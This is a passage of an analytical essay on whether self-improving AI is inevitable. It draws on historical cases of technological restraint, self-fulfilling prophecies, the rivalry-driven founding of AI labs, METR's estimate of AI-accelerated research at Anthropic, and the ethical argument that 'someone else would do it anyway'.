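Both cases suggest that a treaty or a professional norm is not enough by itself. They give less support to the claim about pace. A Chinese court sent He to prison for three years, and no wave of imitators followed. The basic tools were cheap and used in laboratories everywhere, so if edited babies had been bound to arrive on schedule whatever scientists and governments did, other people should have soon followed him.

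### Technologies that people have held back

**Human reproductive cloning.** Scottish scientists produced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, in 1996. Dozens of countries then banned the cloning of people, and in 2005 the United Nations General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration against it. Legislators and scientists objected partly because cloned animals often died young or were born with defects, and partly because they found the idea repugnant. Chinese scientists announced the first monkeys cloned by the same basic technique in 2018, which makes it hard to argue that human cloning is impossible. Yet thirty years after Dolly, nobody has produced credible evidence of a cloned person.

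Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, lists cloning and genetic modification of people among the technologies that countries have barely pursued, even though they have no explicit agreement to hold back and she thinks the technologies would make them more competitive. It is doubtful that cloning would, since few parents want a genetic copy of somebody, and a government that cloned its best scientists would wait decades for any benefit.

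**Heritable genome editing.** Editing embryos is a better test, because many people want to prevent inherited disease. Since late 2015 the US Congress has stopped the country's drug regulator from considering applications for trials, and many other countries prohibit the practice. The usual reasons are that an error would pass to later generations, that other methods already prevent most of the diseases in question, and that parents might move on from preventing disease to choosing traits. This restraint now looks less secure than the restraint on cloning. In 2025 an American start-up called Preventive raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing can be made safe, and little private money of that kind was available when He Jiankui did his experiment. Eight years after his announcement, nobody has turned the method into a medical service.

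**Solar geoengineering.** Spreading reflective particles in the upper atmosphere would cool the planet. AI Impacts estimates that geoengineering could be worth $1–10 trillion a year in reduced warming and cost only $1–10 billion a year, yet those who stand to gain most have not pursued it. Scientists proposed the idea in 1974, but for three decades a taboo kept most of them from working on it. The editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo in 2006, and two years later the number of papers on the subject had grown more than twentyfold. This is a counterexample to the claim about pace, because one respected person's decision apparently sped up a whole field.

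Outdoor trials remained difficult. Harvard researchers planned a balloon flight over Sweden in 2021 to test equipment for a later release of particles, cancelled it after objections from the indigenous Saami people and environmental groups, and ended the project in 2024. Opponents feared unforeseen effects on weather and worried that a cheap remedy would weaken efforts to cut emissions. They also argued that nobody had shown such experiments to be safe, which is somewhat circular, since opposition to experiments is one reason the evidence doesn't exist. Here too restraint has weakened. In 2025 a British government research agency agreed to fund small outdoor experiments, and the start-up Stardust raised $60 million to develop the technology. Nobody has yet deployed it on a scale that would affect the climate.

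**Mirror life.** The molecules of living things have a handedness, like gloves, and a mirror bacterium would be built entirely from the opposite versions. Immune systems might fail to recognise such an organism, and the World Health Organization (WHO) thinks it would probably be impossible to protect every species that mirror bacteria might affect. In December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries published an analysis of the dangers in *Science*, with a detailed technical report, according to WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life*. They concluded that nobody should create mirror bacteria without compelling evidence that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. Several of the 38 had previously had a long-term goal of creating mirror bacteria, according to an announcement by the American genomics institute JCVI.

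Those scientists gave up the goal of making mirror bacteria and tried to persuade everyone else to do the same, rather than reasoning that somebody would make them eventually and that careful people had better do it first. The early results are encouraging. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that the scientists who issued the warning believe no researchers are now actively pursuing mirror bacteria, and that several American funders have confirmed they will not fund such work. Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommends an international code of conduct and voluntary pledges by scientists and funders, as a step toward stronger action by governments.

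It is too early to call this a success, though. Two of the people who wrote the warning say in Think Global Health that the technology is 10 to 30 years away. BBC Science Focus describes a mirror cell as impossible for now, since biologists have not built even an ordinary living cell from scratch. Giving up something that nobody can make yet and nobody is selling is much easier than giving up a product with customers, so the real test will come if a mirror cell is ever a year's work away.

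### How AI Impacts collects its cases

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* is the most direct attempt to study this kind of restraint with AI in mind. It defines a resisted temptation as a case where someone could have expected to gain substantial value from a technology but did not pursue it because they were concerned about harms that would not directly affect them. A company that drops a product because it would lose money does not count. The researchers look for cases by brainstorming, asking other people and searching the literature, then choose a promising one and answer a standard set of questions about it.

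By October 2023, AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* listed three cases the group had investigated: geoengineering, nuclear power in some countries, and vaccine challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers. It also listed eleven cases the group considered plausible but had not investigated, including chlorofluorocarbons (the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer), genetic engineering of people, fracking in some countries, and the use of nuclear explosions in construction. The list included three other failures to pursue valuable technologies, such as the periods of low interest in AI known as AI winters.

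Some countries decided against nuclear power and lost tens of billions of dollars and thousands of lives a year as a result. Safety regulation made American nuclear plants about ten times as expensive to build. Challenge trials might have made COVID-19 vaccines available more than a month sooner, but nobody tested a COVID-19 vaccine this way until regulators had approved several based on ordinary trials.

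However, geoengineering is the only one of these technologies that the whole world has come close to going without. France built many nuclear plants while Italy banned them, and researchers ran at least 60 challenge trials between 1970 and 2018. In these two cases, people slowed a technology or confined it to some places. That is strong evidence against the claim about pace, but almost no evidence against the claim that somebody will eventually build the technology.

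Another reason for doubt, according to AI Impacts, is that the people who declined a technology might not have been able to collect its benefits. Society would gain from cleaner air or an earlier vaccine, but a power company or drug company would receive only a fraction of that gain. The payoff that someone actually turned down might therefore have been closer to $10 billion than to $1 trillion.

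The cases were also chosen by hand, so nobody can calculate a rate from them. A researcher who looks for restraint will find some, while Clune, trying to remember technologies that people had declined, could think of hardly any. A few solid counterexamples refute the claim that humanity always builds powerful technologies soon after it can, but they are not enough to estimate the chance that it will hold back from the next one.

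Technologies that nobody built are also hard to find with either kind of search. Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay on the history of technological restraint, argues that many abandoned technologies had seemed inevitable at the time. People remember new weapons and failed treaties better than abandoned designs. The Manhattan Project, for example, is far more famous than the nuclear weapons programmes that ended without a bomb, although these make up most of the 31 to 38 that states began or considered. If people forget abandoned programmes, Clune's difficulty in thinking of examples is roughly what one would expect even if restraint were fairly common.

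But lists of restraint can also include too much, because people abandon technologies for many reasons. Electric cars lost to petrol cars early in the twentieth century, and some historians emphasise that drivers saw petrol engines as more masculine. Poor batteries are a simpler explanation, and if that is right, the case is not an example of restraint. Maas, who studies AI governance, keeps a long list of candidate cases. He scores each for how strong the restraint was and how well its lessons might transfer to AI, but describes the scores as subjective.

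Delay is also easy to mistake for refusal. Grace cites the researchers who paused some recombinant DNA experiments in the 1970s and then resumed them under agreed guidelines. An observer during the pause might have concluded that biologists had given up genetic engineering. Geoengineering could turn out the same way, especially if warming becomes more damaging. This makes it hard to show that humanity can give up a technology for good, but it matters much less for testing the claim about pace, because that claim denies that people can choose even a delay.

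### What made restraint hold, and how self-improving AI compares

Restraint seems to have been easier when few groups could do the work, nobody stood to make much money from it, outsiders could see it happening, and most people with influence found it disgusting or frightening. The table gives rough judgements of how well each of these four conditions holds in 2026.

| Technology | Few capable groups | Weak profit | Visible work | Shared disgust or fear |
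|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human cloning | Partly | Yes | Only after a birth | Yes |
| Heritable genome editing | No | Partly | Only after a birth | Yes, but less for preventing disease |
| Solar geoengineering | Partly | Mostly | Yes | Partly |
| Mirror bacteria | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes, among specialists |
| Self-improving AI | Yes, for now | No | Partly | Partly |

The small number of groups capable of building self-improving AI is the strongest reason to think it could be restrained. Borretti counts only two companies at the frontier, both in the same city. He says they must spend hundreds of billions of dollars to advance it slightly, and that they share a small pool of experts who keep moving between them. Two is too low, since Google DeepMind and several Chinese developers are not far behind, but his main point holds with a somewhat higher count. Far more countries were once in a position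 to seek nuclear weapons than can now train a leading AI model.

The open-ended route could weaken this condition. A small research team could afford to build the Darwin Gödel Machine because it left the underlying language model unchanged. Recursive's $650 million in funding is a small fraction of what Borretti says the leaders spend. If Recursive is right that its route is the fastest, more groups will be able to follow it, and restraint will become harder.

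The biggest difference between AI and the technologies that people have held back is that AI is easier to profit from. Cloned people, mirror bacteria and the slight cooling from geoengineering are hard to sell, whereas each improvement in an AI system that writes software can be sold immediately. AI Impacts expected the value of AI to be easier to capture than that of nuclear power or geoengineering, and was already citing Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI as a sign of how much companies hoped to earn.

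Borretti and Grace reply that an AI that destroyed its makers would be worth nothing to them. That is true, but it removes the incentive to build AI only for people who think disaster is likely. A developer who thinks it is unlikely, or who expects to sell ten useful versions before the dangerous one, still has a strong reason to continue.

A large data centre is hard to hide, and in that respect AI resembles nuclear power more than gene editing. But AI Impacts notes that outsiders may find it difficult to tell whether a data centre is training an AI or updating a search engine. Self-improvement is even harder to observe, because it consists largely of a company running its own models on its own code.

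This also weakens one of the ways restraint slowed nuclear power. A technology normally gets cheaper as people build more of it. From about 1970, regulation and protest reduced the number of new reactors, so engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply and safely, and the high cost then put off more buyers. AI Impacts is unsure whether limits on deployment would slow dangerous AI in the same way. A company that uses its AI for its own research can learn a great deal from it without releasing it.

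AI inspires both shared fear and enthusiasm, often in the same people. Specialists on mirror life largely agreed that nobody should build it, but open-endedness researchers have reached no such agreement. The geoengineering taboo took hold early, when few scientists had a stake in the subject. AI Impacts doubts that a taboo would work as well in AI, where many people have already built their careers.

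Technologies also differ in how much failure the world can tolerate. For someone worried about nuclear waste, two power plants are about twice as bad as one, so a policy that prevents most plants prevents most of the harm. If a single AI system could endanger everyone, stopping nine developers out of ten might not be nearly enough. He Jiankui's experiment affected a handful of children, but an equivalent breach with self-improving AI could matter far more, even if nobody copied it.

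Norms like those that held back cloning would probably not be enough to stop self-improving AI. Enforceable laws have a better chance. In AI Impacts' cases, regulators were able to block technologies worth billions, partly because the public blames regulators for approving something harmful but rarely for blocking something useful. Slowing the technology is easier than stopping it, and most of the cases suggest that people can slow it.

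### Writers who deny that AI is inevitable

Several recent writers reject the inevitability premise outright. In *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?*, the philosopher Eisikovits (2024) calls it the latest form of technological determinism, the belief that an innovation is unstoppable once people have started working on it. He writes mostly about whether businesses, universities and armies must adopt AI. Some of his evidence has aged badly, such as a 2024 report that AI had had almost no economic effect. His smartphone example holds up better, since phones seemed to be a fact of life for teenagers until school districts started banning them. But those bans changed how people use an existing invention and didn't prevent or delay its creation.

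Eisikovits also advises readers to notice who is calling AI inevitable, since AI companies profit from its adoption. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan objects to technologists who present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can make it safe. Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI who spoke to Carnegie Council, insists that technology reflects deliberate human decisions. Having a stake in a conclusion is a good reason for others to check the argument, but it isn't evidence that the argument is wrong. Clune was already inclined to think AI-GAs were inevitable in 2019, seven years before the launch of a company that stood to benefit from that belief.

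The journalist Garrison Lovely argued against inevitability in the *Guardian* in July 2025. According to its subtitle, his later book *Obsolete*, reviewed in Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), explains how to stop the AI industry's race to replace people. Borretti goes furthest, arguing that governments should prevent anyone from building superintelligence. He thinks it would leave people economically useless and then powerless, and that no law or institution could repair this afterwards. He answers the objection that China would build it anyway by saying that if Americans can understand why it would be catastrophic, so can the Chinese, and that neither side has an interest in destroying itself.

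A defender of Clune can accept much of this. These writers show that humanity *could* refrain, but a researcher deciding what to do this year needs to know whether it *will*. The leading companies are trying to automate their own research, and no agreement now stops them. Every capable group would also have to hold back for as long as the danger lasts, because a single success is enough to build the technology. The number of capable groups is small now but will probably grow as computing gets cheaper and methods spread. The defender can grant that "inevitable" may be an exaggeration and still argue that the technology is very likely unless governments intervene, which they show little sign of doing, and that this gives a careful researcher much the same reasons to lead.

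This is a good reply to anyone who says self-improving AI probably won't be built. It gives much weaker support to the claim about pace, because the concentration Borretti describes makes each participant matter more. Suppose several teams work independently, each with the same small chance of success every year. Adding a fourth team to three cuts the expected wait by a quarter, while adding a thirty-first to thirty cuts it by only about 3%. Real laboratories are not independent. A new company that hires from the others shortens the wait by less than this, and one that publishes a new method, or brings in money that would otherwise have gone elsewhere, may shorten it by more. But a well-funded company with some of the field's leading researchers would probably make some difference to the date, and Recursive's founders presumably expect theirs to.

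## Can predicting that AI will be built help to get it built?

Clune and his co-founders predict self-improving AI and are also trying to build it. If enough people try to build it because they predict it, the prediction may come true partly because they made it. In that case, the prediction is not evidence that the technology was inevitable.

### What makes a prediction self-fulfilling

Robert Merton, whose count of simultaneous discoveries is some of the best evidence for inevitability, had earlier described how a prediction can make itself true. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, Merton (1948) imagined a sound bank in 1932 whose depositors hear a rumour that it is insolvent. They rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails because no bank can repay everyone at once. The prophecy begins as "a false definition of the situation", and the behaviour it provokes makes it true. A prediction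 about people can change what they do, whereas predicting the return of Halley's comet doesn't affect its orbit. Merton also mentioned two countries that believe war between them is "inevitable" and arm against each other until they fight. He wrote that the prophet will afterwards cite events as proof of having been right from the beginning.

Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, sets two conditions for a prophecy to count as self-fulfilling. A different belief would have led to a different outcome, and at least some of the people involved must wrongly think that their belief merely reflected the facts. British drivers keep left because they expect other drivers to, but they know this, so their expectation fails the second condition. Strictly, a founder's prediction that AI will be built also fails it if he admits that his company is speeding AI up. But his prediction could still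 hasten the technology, so the first condition matters more here.

Let b be the probability that influential people give to self-improving AI arriving by some date, and let f(b) be the probability that it does arrive by then if they believe b. A forecast is accurate when b = f(b). If f(b) is 0.9 whatever people believe, only a forecast of 90% is accurate. If instead f(0.9) = 0.9 and f(0.1) = 0.1, a forecast of either 90% or 10% would be accurate if people believed it. Seeing whether the technology arrives isn't enough to tell these two cases apart.

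The slope of f is probably somewhere in between, and it depends on the date. For 2100, f is probably almost flat, because so many people will have had time to try. For 2028, it could be quite steep, because a year's delay in hiring or funding might mean missing the date.

A prediction could make self-improving AI more likely in at least four ways. It could attract researchers, bring in funding, weaken support for regulation, or persuade rivals that a race has begun.

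### Researchers and money

Clune's 2019 paper openly tried to recruit researchers. It told them that small teams could start at once on algorithms that might produce general AI, whereas the manual path might eventually need something like the Apollo programme. Clune also suggested that working on AI-GAs would future-proof their careers. He asked whether, if they could go back 15 years, they would want to spend their working lives improving HOG and SIFT, two hand-designed methods of describing images that learned methods had since replaced. He argued that researchers should join the learned approach early because it will win, and each one who does so makes that prediction a little more likely to come true.

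But Clune also thought AI-generating algorithms were worth studying even if another approach produced general AI first, because they would help explain how evolution produced intelligence. Someone could join the field for that reason without believing that anything was inevitable. The field has grown since 2019, but so has almost every other kind of AI research, so its growth is weak evidence that the paper brought people in.

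He also asked for investment. Even someone who gave AI-GAs only a 1–5% chance of being the first route to general AI, he argued, should want a matching share of resources to go to them. That would mean 200 to 1,000 of every 20,000 AI researchers working on AI-GAs, at a time when very few were. More investment raises the chance that AI-GAs come first, and under this rule the higher chance justifies more investment.

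Someone worried about safety may also judge the rule differently. Clune considered AI-GAs the more dangerous route, so raising their chance of coming first from 1% to 5% is an improvement only if the extra speed is worth the extra danger. He acknowledged this condition and thought it was met.

Seven years later, on 13 May 2026, Recursive Superintelligence announced its funding at a valuation of $4.65 billion, according to The Next Web's *A four-month-old startup just raised $650 million to build AI* (2026). Tech.eu puts the sum at over $650 million. The company had fewer than 30 employees and no product. GV, the venture capital arm of Google's parent company, led the round with the American firm Greycroft, and the chip makers Nvidia and AMD took part. Recursive planned to train a system with the abilities of "50,000 doctors" to automate AI research, and then to run what it called a "Level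 1" autonomous training system.

It is hard to know how much the prediction helped the company raise money. In its launch statement, the company predicted which path to superintelligence would be fastest, and investors presumably found this plausible. But they were also backing well-known researchers, and Nvidia and AMD sell the chips that such a company needs. Investors may also fund a technology because they think it is likely enough to be profitable, even if they don't think it is inevitable.

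Investors could still favour people who make confident predictions, without anyone being dishonest. In Biggs's example, the homeopaths who believe most sincerely in their remedies produce the strongest placebo effect, so they attract more patients than their cautious colleagues. A founder who is sure that self-improving AI is coming soon probably makes a better pitch than one who gives it a 30% chance. If so, the people with the most money to build it will tend to be those who were surest it was coming.

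### Regulation and rivals

In arguments about regulation, the inevitability premise usually appears as a claim about China. In a *New York Times* interview in May 2025, Vice President JD Vance was unsure whether the United States could pause AI development if it needed to. If America paused and China did not, he said, Americans might be "enslaved" to Chinese AI. This applies the reasoning of steps 1 to 3 to countries. But Vance had other objections to AI regulation, including its cost to a growing industry, so he might well have opposed a pause even if he had thought China was far behind.

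The same forecast can also strengthen the case for regulation. Merton noted that some prophecies are "suicidal", meaning that they change people's behaviour in ways that stop them from coming true. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks that recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away and would probably go very badly. He concludes that Congress should subpoena Anthropic, and points out that governments could stop the laboratories or the laboratories could stop themselves. A forecast that AI is coming soon gives people a reason to act, and it weakens support for regulation only if they also hear that nothing can stop AI.

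Competitors also hear these forecasts. The Next Web reports that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark sees a roughly 60% chance that, by the end of 2028, an AI system will be able to train a more powerful successor without human involvement. A competitor that believes this, and also believes that the first company to get there will keep extending its lead, has a reason to hurry.

The clearest example of a rival hurrying, though, followed the release of a product. Google had a chatbot but was reluctant to release it, partly because it feared damaging its reputation. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google's management declared a "code red", and within ten weeks of the release Google had announced a competitor. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, which had invested heavily in OpenAI, said of Google that he wanted people to know "that we made them dance". The working product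 was far more persuasive than a prediction, although OpenAI had itself been started because of one.

### Laboratories founded for fear of other laboratories

Emails made public through Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI show how the company began. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that he had been thinking about whether it was possible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that the answer was almost definitely no. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it seemed "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Altman asked whether Y Combinator should start a "Manhattan Project for AI", and said the project would obviously comply with all regulation and aggressively support it. Musk replied that this was probably worth a conversation. They announced OpenAI that December.

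Altman's email contains most of the "better us than others" argument in a few lines, including the demand to be *first*, which Clune's texts leave out. The email is also unusually good evidence because Altman stated the belief before anyone had acted on it.

Google already owned DeepMind, a London laboratory whose co-founder Shane Legg had said in 2011 that AI was his number one risk for the century. So Altman and Musk set out to compete with a company that employed people who worried about the same danger. OpenAI's founders soon distrusted one another too. In September 2017 Ilya Sutskever reminded Musk that OpenAI was meant to prevent whoever controlled general AI from becoming a dictator. Musk feared that DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, might become one, but Sutskever warned that the company structure under discussion would allow Musk to do the same.

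Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018. He registered his own AI company, xAI, in March 2023, the month he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Dario Amodei and several colleagues had left OpenAI by early 2021 to found Anthropic. Amodei later said it is unproductive to argue with someone else's vision, and better to leave with people you trust and carry out your own. Anthropic's 2026 constitution for its model Claude describes the company as a "calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have developers focused on safety at the frontier. Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman in 2023, left OpenAI in 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence. Its founders promised to insulate safety from short-term commercial pressure.

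In nine years, a plan to keep Google from building AI first had led to four more laboratories. This is the best evidence that predicting AI helps to get it built. The fear that someone less trustworthy would build it was only part of the cause, since the founders also wanted scientific success, money and control, and some of them had fallen out. Many of their employees would otherwise have done similar work at Google, whose researchers published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017 without help from OpenAI. Somebody would probably have built powerful language models anyway, but OpenAI probably made it happen sooner, because Google was in no hurry to release its chatbot until OpenAI released one.

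### The fear of a German bomb

The original Manhattan Project also began with a fear that a worse actor, Nazi Germany, would build the bomb first. German chemists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938. In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter, written largely by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that extremely powerful bombs might be possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized.

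Their fear was reasonable, because Germany had some of the best physicists in the world and a bomb that only Hitler had would have been a catastrophe. In 1939, a mistake in one direction would have been far worse than a mistake in the other, and waiting for better evidence was itself dangerous. Biggs argues that people tend to act on uncertain beliefs under these conditions.

Evidence later showed that there was no German bomb to beat. In early 1942 the German army concluded that a bomb would not be ready in time to affect the war, and Germany never built the huge factories it would have needed. The United States began building its own factories that year, and the project eventually cost about $2 billion. In November 1944 an American intelligence mission in Strasbourg found the papers of the German physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, which indicated that Germany had no bomb and was not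 close to one.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had come to Los Alamos with the British team, explained in *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985) why he left. He had worked on the bomb only because he thought the threat of retaliation might stop Hitler from using one. In March 1944 he was disturbed to hear General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, say over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Late that year James Chadwick, the head of the British team, told him the Germans had given up on building a bomb. Rotblat asked to leave, and departed on Christmas Eve. Historians generally regard him as the only scientist to leave Los Alamos for reasons of conscience.

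Rotblat thought that most of those who stayed did so out of scientific curiosity. They wanted to find out whether the bomb would work before debating its use. Others hoped it would save American lives in the war with Japan, or feared for their careers, and he believed that the majority were content to let someone else decide how their work would be used. He was writing 40 years later about people he had disagreed with, so this may be too harsh. In July 1945 about 70 scientists, most of them at the project's Chicago laboratory, signed a petition urging the president not to use the bomb on Japan without first offering terms of surrender, but by then they had already helped to build the weapon.

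The scientists had feared a German bomb, but Germany never built one, so this wasn't quite a self-fulfilling prophecy in Merton's sense. Their false belief did help to make a broader one true, that somebody would soon have the bomb. The Allied bomb effort also gave others a reason to start. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing work on fission. He inferred that the two countries were secretly working on a bomb, and urged Stalin to build one too. The first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, was essentially a copy of an American design that spies had obtained. Some country would very likely have built nuclear weapons eventually, but probably not by 1945 without the fear of Germany.

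The scientists can't be blamed for acting in 1939 on what they knew. But almost none of them left when their original reason disappeared, which should worry someone who founds a laboratory for fear of a rival. By then the scientists had colleagues, an unfinished problem and new reasons to continue.

### Self-improving AI without AI-GAs

None of this shows that Clune's own prediction had much effect. By 2026 the leading companies were automating AI research using methods that owe little to AI-GAs. They train language models on enormous amounts of text and then, as Salvaggio explains, train them further on problems whose answers a computer can check, especially in mathematics and programming. The models then help to write the code for their successors. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, the share of Anthropic's code written by Claude rose from under 5% before the first release of its programming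 tool, Claude Code, to 80%. Commenting on OpenAI's account of its own research, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes 2026 as the year that work with coding agents took off at OpenAI and almost everywhere else.

A company that sells a good programming assistant and employs hundreds of programmers will naturally let them use it, whether or not anyone has predicted it. If Clune had never written about AI-GAs, Anthropic and OpenAI would almost certainly have done the same, probably at about the same time.

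The most detailed evidence on how far this has gone is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying internal data on Anthropic's models, computing power and workforce, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR also guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

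Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a main estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), based on an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, progress without its help would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before. Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. METR also thinks that causes other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

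Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR reports that the company wanted to withhold confidential details that might help its competitors move faster. That is a sensible precaution, and also a sign that Anthropic expects its rivals to learn from its success. Salvaggio describes the report as commissioned by Anthropic, though according to Bot Mutiny, METR says it took no payment beyond free use of Anthropic's models.

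Salvaggio's more important objection is that benchmarks mostly measure tasks with checkable answers. He cites an experiment in which AI agents tackled research questions from unpublished conference papers, and the papers' authors graded the results. The agents could set up experiments, but they kept pursuing approaches that had clearly failed. He has a fair point that a doubling on well-specified tasks shouldn't be treated as a doubling on all tasks, although models are improving so quickly that any particular failure may not last long.

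Whether all this already counts as recursive self-improvement depends partly on the definition. Some people use the term whenever a model's abilities help produce better models, while others reserve it for cases where this feedback is strong (METR, 2026). Anthropic has told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) says she thinks Anthropic has already met it. She works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

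The defence of Clune is strong even at the low end of METR's range. People with no particular interest in AI-GAs have built AI that noticeably speeds up AI development, roughly as he said would happen. On this evidence, his 2026 prediction that humanity will make self-improving AI was a good one.

The defence has two weaknesses, however. First, it applies to Clune's research programme but not to the "better us than others" argument, because OpenAI began with that argument and Anthropic relies on a version of it. Both are leading companies now automating AI research, and they might not exist if their founders had not believed that powerful AI was coming anyway. Second, the defence undermines one reason for working on AI-GAs. If the large laboratories are reaching self-improvement through language models, nobody has shown that the open-ended route was inevitable.

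Believing in the danger doesn't necessarily slow a company down either. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports that Anthropic sped up while Amodei was calling for slower progress in model capabilities. He could sincerely want every company to slow down and still think it pointless for his own to slow down alone. But if the head of each company thinks this way, all of them will keep going, and each will see the others' progress as proof that it was right not to stop.

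### How to tell an accurate forecast from a self-fulfilling one

Researchers have faced the same problem with bank runs, and their results are somewhat reassuring for forecasters. Belief mattered, but usually less than the bank's underlying condition. Economic historians compared American banks that failed in the 1930s with those that survived and, as Biggs reports, found that the failed banks had mostly been in worse condition beforehand. Runs forced some sound banks to close temporarily but seldom destroyed them, because large depositors knew enough about the banks' finances to keep their money there.

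In an experiment with a music website, researchers reversed the popularity rankings, so that users thought the least downloaded songs were the most popular. Downloads of the worst songs rose and downloads of the best ones fell, but over time the very best songs climbed back up the rankings. If AI development works the same way, confident predictions could change who leads and when a system arrives, but have little effect on whether anyone ever builds it.

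One way to test this for AI is to look at people who did not share the belief. If developers who never took superintelligence seriously reach similar systems at about the same time, the belief probably mattered little. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. So the acceleration did not depend on outside experts expecting it. This is much weaker evidence about the people inside the companies, who did expect the acceleration and decided what to spend.

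Accidents that change how much work is done, but not how feasible the work is, would be more informative. Suppose a laboratory loses its funding because interest rates rise, or half its researchers because the founders quarrel. If the field hardly slows, other people were ready to do the same work, whereas if a line of research stops for years, its success had depended on the few who believed in it. Private emails and investors' memos would also help, particularly if they record what people would have done had they thought their rivals were ten years behind.

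What happens to Recursive, Clune's company, may show whether predicting AI-GAs helps to get them built. If Recursive discovers an open-ended method that works, and the larger laboratories abandon their own plans and copy it, Clune's prediction that this could be the fastest route will have come true largely because he and his colleagues acted on it. If the larger laboratories build self-improving AI first, using language models, he will have been right that it was coming, but his company won't have brought it about.

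## If someone else would do it anyway, is it right to do it? The philosophical arguments

Even if self-improving AI is coming whatever any one researcher does, it could still be wrong to help build it. People have long defended making and selling weapons by saying "someone else would do it anyway". Christensen, in *Selling Weapons to Oppressive Regimes*, mentions a report that Prince Charles once defended his appearance at a Dubai arms fair this way. Philosophers have worked out in some detail when this is a good defence.

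### George the chemist

The philosopher Bernard Williams published the best-known example in 1973. As the University of Notre Dame's *Bernard Williams, "Against Utilitarianism"* retells it, George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry, is in poor health and can't find work. His wife has to support the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare. George says he can't accept because he opposes chemical weapons. The older man replies that if George refuses, the job will go to another chemist who has no such scruples and would pursue the research with more zeal.

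A utilitarian, who thinks the right act is the one that does most for everyone's welfare, would tell George to take the job. His family would be better off, and the weapons would probably be developed more slowly. His distress counts, but only as one harm to be weighed with the other effects.

Williams had two objections, according to Pomona College's *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2019). Utilitarianism makes George responsible for what the other chemist would do, as well as for his own actions. It also tells him to give his own deepest commitments no more weight than anybody else's, and Williams thought a person who did this would not really have commitments. He said that utilitarians reach their answer without understanding why the choice is hard, though he did not say the answer must be wrong. Utilitarians can reply that George should also ask whether his commitments are worth having,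 and that someone who opposes chemical weapons should presumably want fewer of them.

In *The moral problem of worse actors*, Wisor (2014) takes a position in between. He thinks it can be permissible to do something bad to keep out someone worse, and even obligatory if the difference is large enough, but that the act remains objectionable and creates further duties. In his view, George should say openly that the work is bad, support rules that would stop everyone from doing it, and help compensate the victims. Wisor also thinks George could keep his integrity if he took the job reluctantly, but that if he kept accepting promotions and productivity bonuses, nobody should believe he was there to limit the damage.

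Let C be the expected harm George would do in the job, D the harm the keener chemist would do, and q the probability that someone like the keener chemist fills the job if George refuses. The expected harm is C if George accepts and qD if he refuses, so on a utilitarian calculation that leaves his family aside, he should accept if C < qD. In Williams's story q is 1, so George only has to be slightly less harmful than his rival. If q were 0.4, he would have to do less than 40% of the harm his rival would do.

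An AI researcher who takes an existing job may be in roughly George's position. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) explains why he was joining Anthropic to help design Claude's character, even though he thinks no developer has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. Anthropic would presumably have hired someone else otherwise, perhaps someone less worried.

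Founding a company is different. When George takes the job, the keener chemist can't have it, but nobody at OpenAI lost a job when Clune co-founded Recursive. Any harm the new company does is added to the harm its rivals do, so it reduces the total only if it makes the rivals less harmful by a larger amount. Whether it would instead make them hurry is a separate question. Wisor limits his argument to cases where doing the bad thing stops someone else from doing it. He deliberately excludes cases like arms sales to a war zone where every sale adds more weapons.

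George also does good mainly by working slowly. He doesn't recruit other chemists, raise money for the laboratory or publish better methods. Clune wants the brightest people to join him, and his company advertises the fastest path. Clune can reply that, unlike George, he thinks the technology would be good on balance, which is a reasonable ground for helping to build it. But then his argument relies on the technology's benefits, and what a rival would have done matters much less.

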